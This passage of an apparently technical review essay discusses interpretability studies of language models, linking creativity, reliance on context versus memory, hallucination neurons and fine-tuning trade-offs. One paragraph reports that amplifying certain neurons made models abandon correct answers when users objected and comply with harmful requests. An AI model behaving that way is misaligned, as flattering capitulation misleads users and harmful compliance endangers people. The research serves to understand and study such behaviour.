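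Part of this asymmetry may come from the prompt, which told the models to copy the answer from the context whenever it appeared there. It should be easier to push a model toward following its instructions than toward violating them. Farahani and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction may have affected what they measured.

Even if a direction can change how much a model relies on context, that reliance still varies with the prompt. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context*, tested 31 models with false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London." Rewording the question could change how often a model answered from memory by 80 percentage points or more. Inserting a paragraph about plant cells between the statement and the question raised the share of answers that followed the false statement from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B, but lowered it in some Qwen3 and Ministral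 models. If these models have a control like the one in Llama, its setting must depend heavily on the wording of the prompt.

### Two lines of research that have not met

None of these experiments tested whether creativity and context reliance change together. Glazer and colleagues gave their models no document that contradicted the models. Neither Minder and colleagues nor Farahani and colleagues scored creativity. None of the three teams compared a creativity vector with a direction for context reliance.

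Two of the teams studied Llama-3.1-8B, and their findings involve nearby layers. Minder and colleagues could switch the model between relying on memory and relying on context by changing attention in layers 12 to 16. The four Llama components for which Glazer and colleagues list corrected answers are in layers 11, 13, 15 and 16, and their creativity vector comes from layer 14. This is a reason to look for shared controls, but weak evidence of them, because each layer has 32 heads and thousands of dimensions, which leaves plenty of room for unrelated controls.

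### From wrong answers to false premises

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) come closer to connecting the two balances, though they studied errors rather than creativity. They searched for individual neurons, the smallest units of the feed-forward parts, whose activity predicts that an answer will be wrong, and found that fewer than one neuron in a thousand was enough. In Llama 3.3 70B, the selected neurons identified wrong trivia answers with 82.7% accuracy, compared with 68.4% for the same number of random neurons.

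The researchers then multiplied the activity of these neurons by factors from 0 to 3. In six models, stronger activity generally made the model more likely to accept a false premise in a question, such as that cats have feathers. It also made models more likely to follow a misleading passage, give up a correct answer when a user objected, and comply with harmful requests. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons promote compliance in general, and that making up an answer is one way of complying with a question.

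One could combine this with the results on stories. If creativity goes with hallucination, and hallucination goes with accepting false input, then perhaps creativity goes with accepting input. But similarity doesn't carry over from one pair to the next in this way. If a is the cosine similarity between creativity and hallucination, and b the one between hallucination and acceptance, the similarity between creativity and acceptance can lie anywhere in the range

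a · b ± √( (1 − a²)(1 − b²) )

Suppose both are 0.69, the value for creativity and hallucination in Llama. The value for creativity and acceptance could then be anywhere from −0.05 to 1, so the two could point the same way or be unrelated.

The neurons are also less distinctive than they first appeared. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the work on two models with 4 billion weights. A handful of neurons again predicted errors, but in one of the models 19 of the 22 selected neurons closely tracked others that the method had not selected, so it could almost as easily have picked a different set.

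Disabling nine of the selected neurons lowered Gemma 3's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, whereas disabling neurons that cause errors would be expected to raise it. Cavus and colleagues did not retest whether the neurons make a model accept misleading passages, so the evidence on that question, which matters most for openness, still comes from the original study.

### What training has shown

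An older study, *Dancing in Chains*, has some evidence on the original question, which was about training. Training Vicuna-7B to keep to supplied texts lowered its instruction-following scores by 37.9%. The researchers also took a LLaMA-7B model that had learned to keep to its texts and trained it on open-ended requests. Its instruction-following score rose from 0.30 to 0.74, but its faithfulness in summaries and full-sentence answers fell from 0.82 to 0.55.

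Length accounts for some of this, since the judge may prefer longer responses, which also have more room for unsupported claims. In a sample of Vicuna's responses, the loss in instruction following was 36.8% overall but 22.0% among responses whose length had not changed much.

Open-ended requests include creative writing, but GPT-4 judged how well responses followed the requests, not how original they were. Faithfulness also differs from context reliance. For example, a model could accept from its context that Paris is in England and then invent a cricket ground there, showing high context reliance but low faithfulness. Training for open-ended writing could therefore make a model add more of its own material without changing how readily it accepts what it reads.

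Better training examples reduced the conflict between faithfulness and instruction following. The researchers had a model generate several responses to each prompt, scored them for both qualities, and trained the model further on the best ones. With only 8,000 extra examples, faithfulness rose by up to 18.8% compared with mixing the two kinds of data, and instruction following did not get worse. At least part of the conflict therefore came from the choice of examples.

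Later models don't show a consistent effect of training either. Fouilhé and colleagues compared pretrained models with versions their developers had trained further. Averaged across six kinds of fact, the further training lowered the use of memory by 12.7 percentage points in Qwen3 and by 5.0 in the Reasoning version of Ministral 3, but raised it by 20.9 in the Instruct version of Ministral 3. The researchers didn't score these models' creativity, so the comparison can't show whether creativity and reliance on context changed together.

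### How the two could be linked

The two balances could be linked in several ways, and each would leave different traces.

Invention and openness to new input might depend on some of the same components. If so, disabling the components that matter for stories should change how often a model's answers follow a document, even on a simple question about a capital city. The direction of the change is hard to predict, because an attention head that makes unexpected words more likely might make both the remembered answer and the document's answer less likely. After reading that the capital of France is Rome, the model might output "Lyon". An experiment that counted only "Paris" and "Rome" would miss this effect.

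Another possibility is that both behaviors depend on whether the model represents a text as fiction. A model that treats its input as a story might both invent details and go along with the premise. Glazer and colleagues touch on this idea when they note that the *Harry Potter* books appeal to readers by mixing fact with fabrication, and suggest that such invention could leak into factual tasks. But they didn't test it, and their creativity vector is poorly suited to testing it. Both prompts in each pair asked for a story, so the subtraction should cancel out most of what distinguishes fiction from fact.

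If this explanation is right, labeling the same text as a novel or as a news report should change both how much the model invents and how readily it accepts a premise. The model should also stop accepting the premise when the story ends, because it would only be supposing it.

Invention and openness to new input might also be linked only through the training data. Many examples of creative writing begin with a premise from the user, and a good response accepts the premise and invents something new. Training on such examples could strengthen two separate skills at once. In that case, a developer could separate them by adding examples that need only one of the skills, such as inventive stories with no premise and dry summaries of surprising reports.

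| Link | Disabling story components | Labeling a text as fiction | Changing the mix of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared components | Changes context reliance | Not needed for the effect | Separates the two only if the model learns to use other components |
| Shared sense of fiction | Changes context reliance if those components help to detect fiction | Changes both | Works if it teaches the model to tell fiction from fact |
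| Shared training data | Leaves context reliance alone | Not needed for the effect | Separates the two |

More than one of these could be true of the same model. A link that starts in the data might become a link between components if two skills that usually appear together are easier to learn with one shared head. The link might then be easier to undo early in training than in a finished model.
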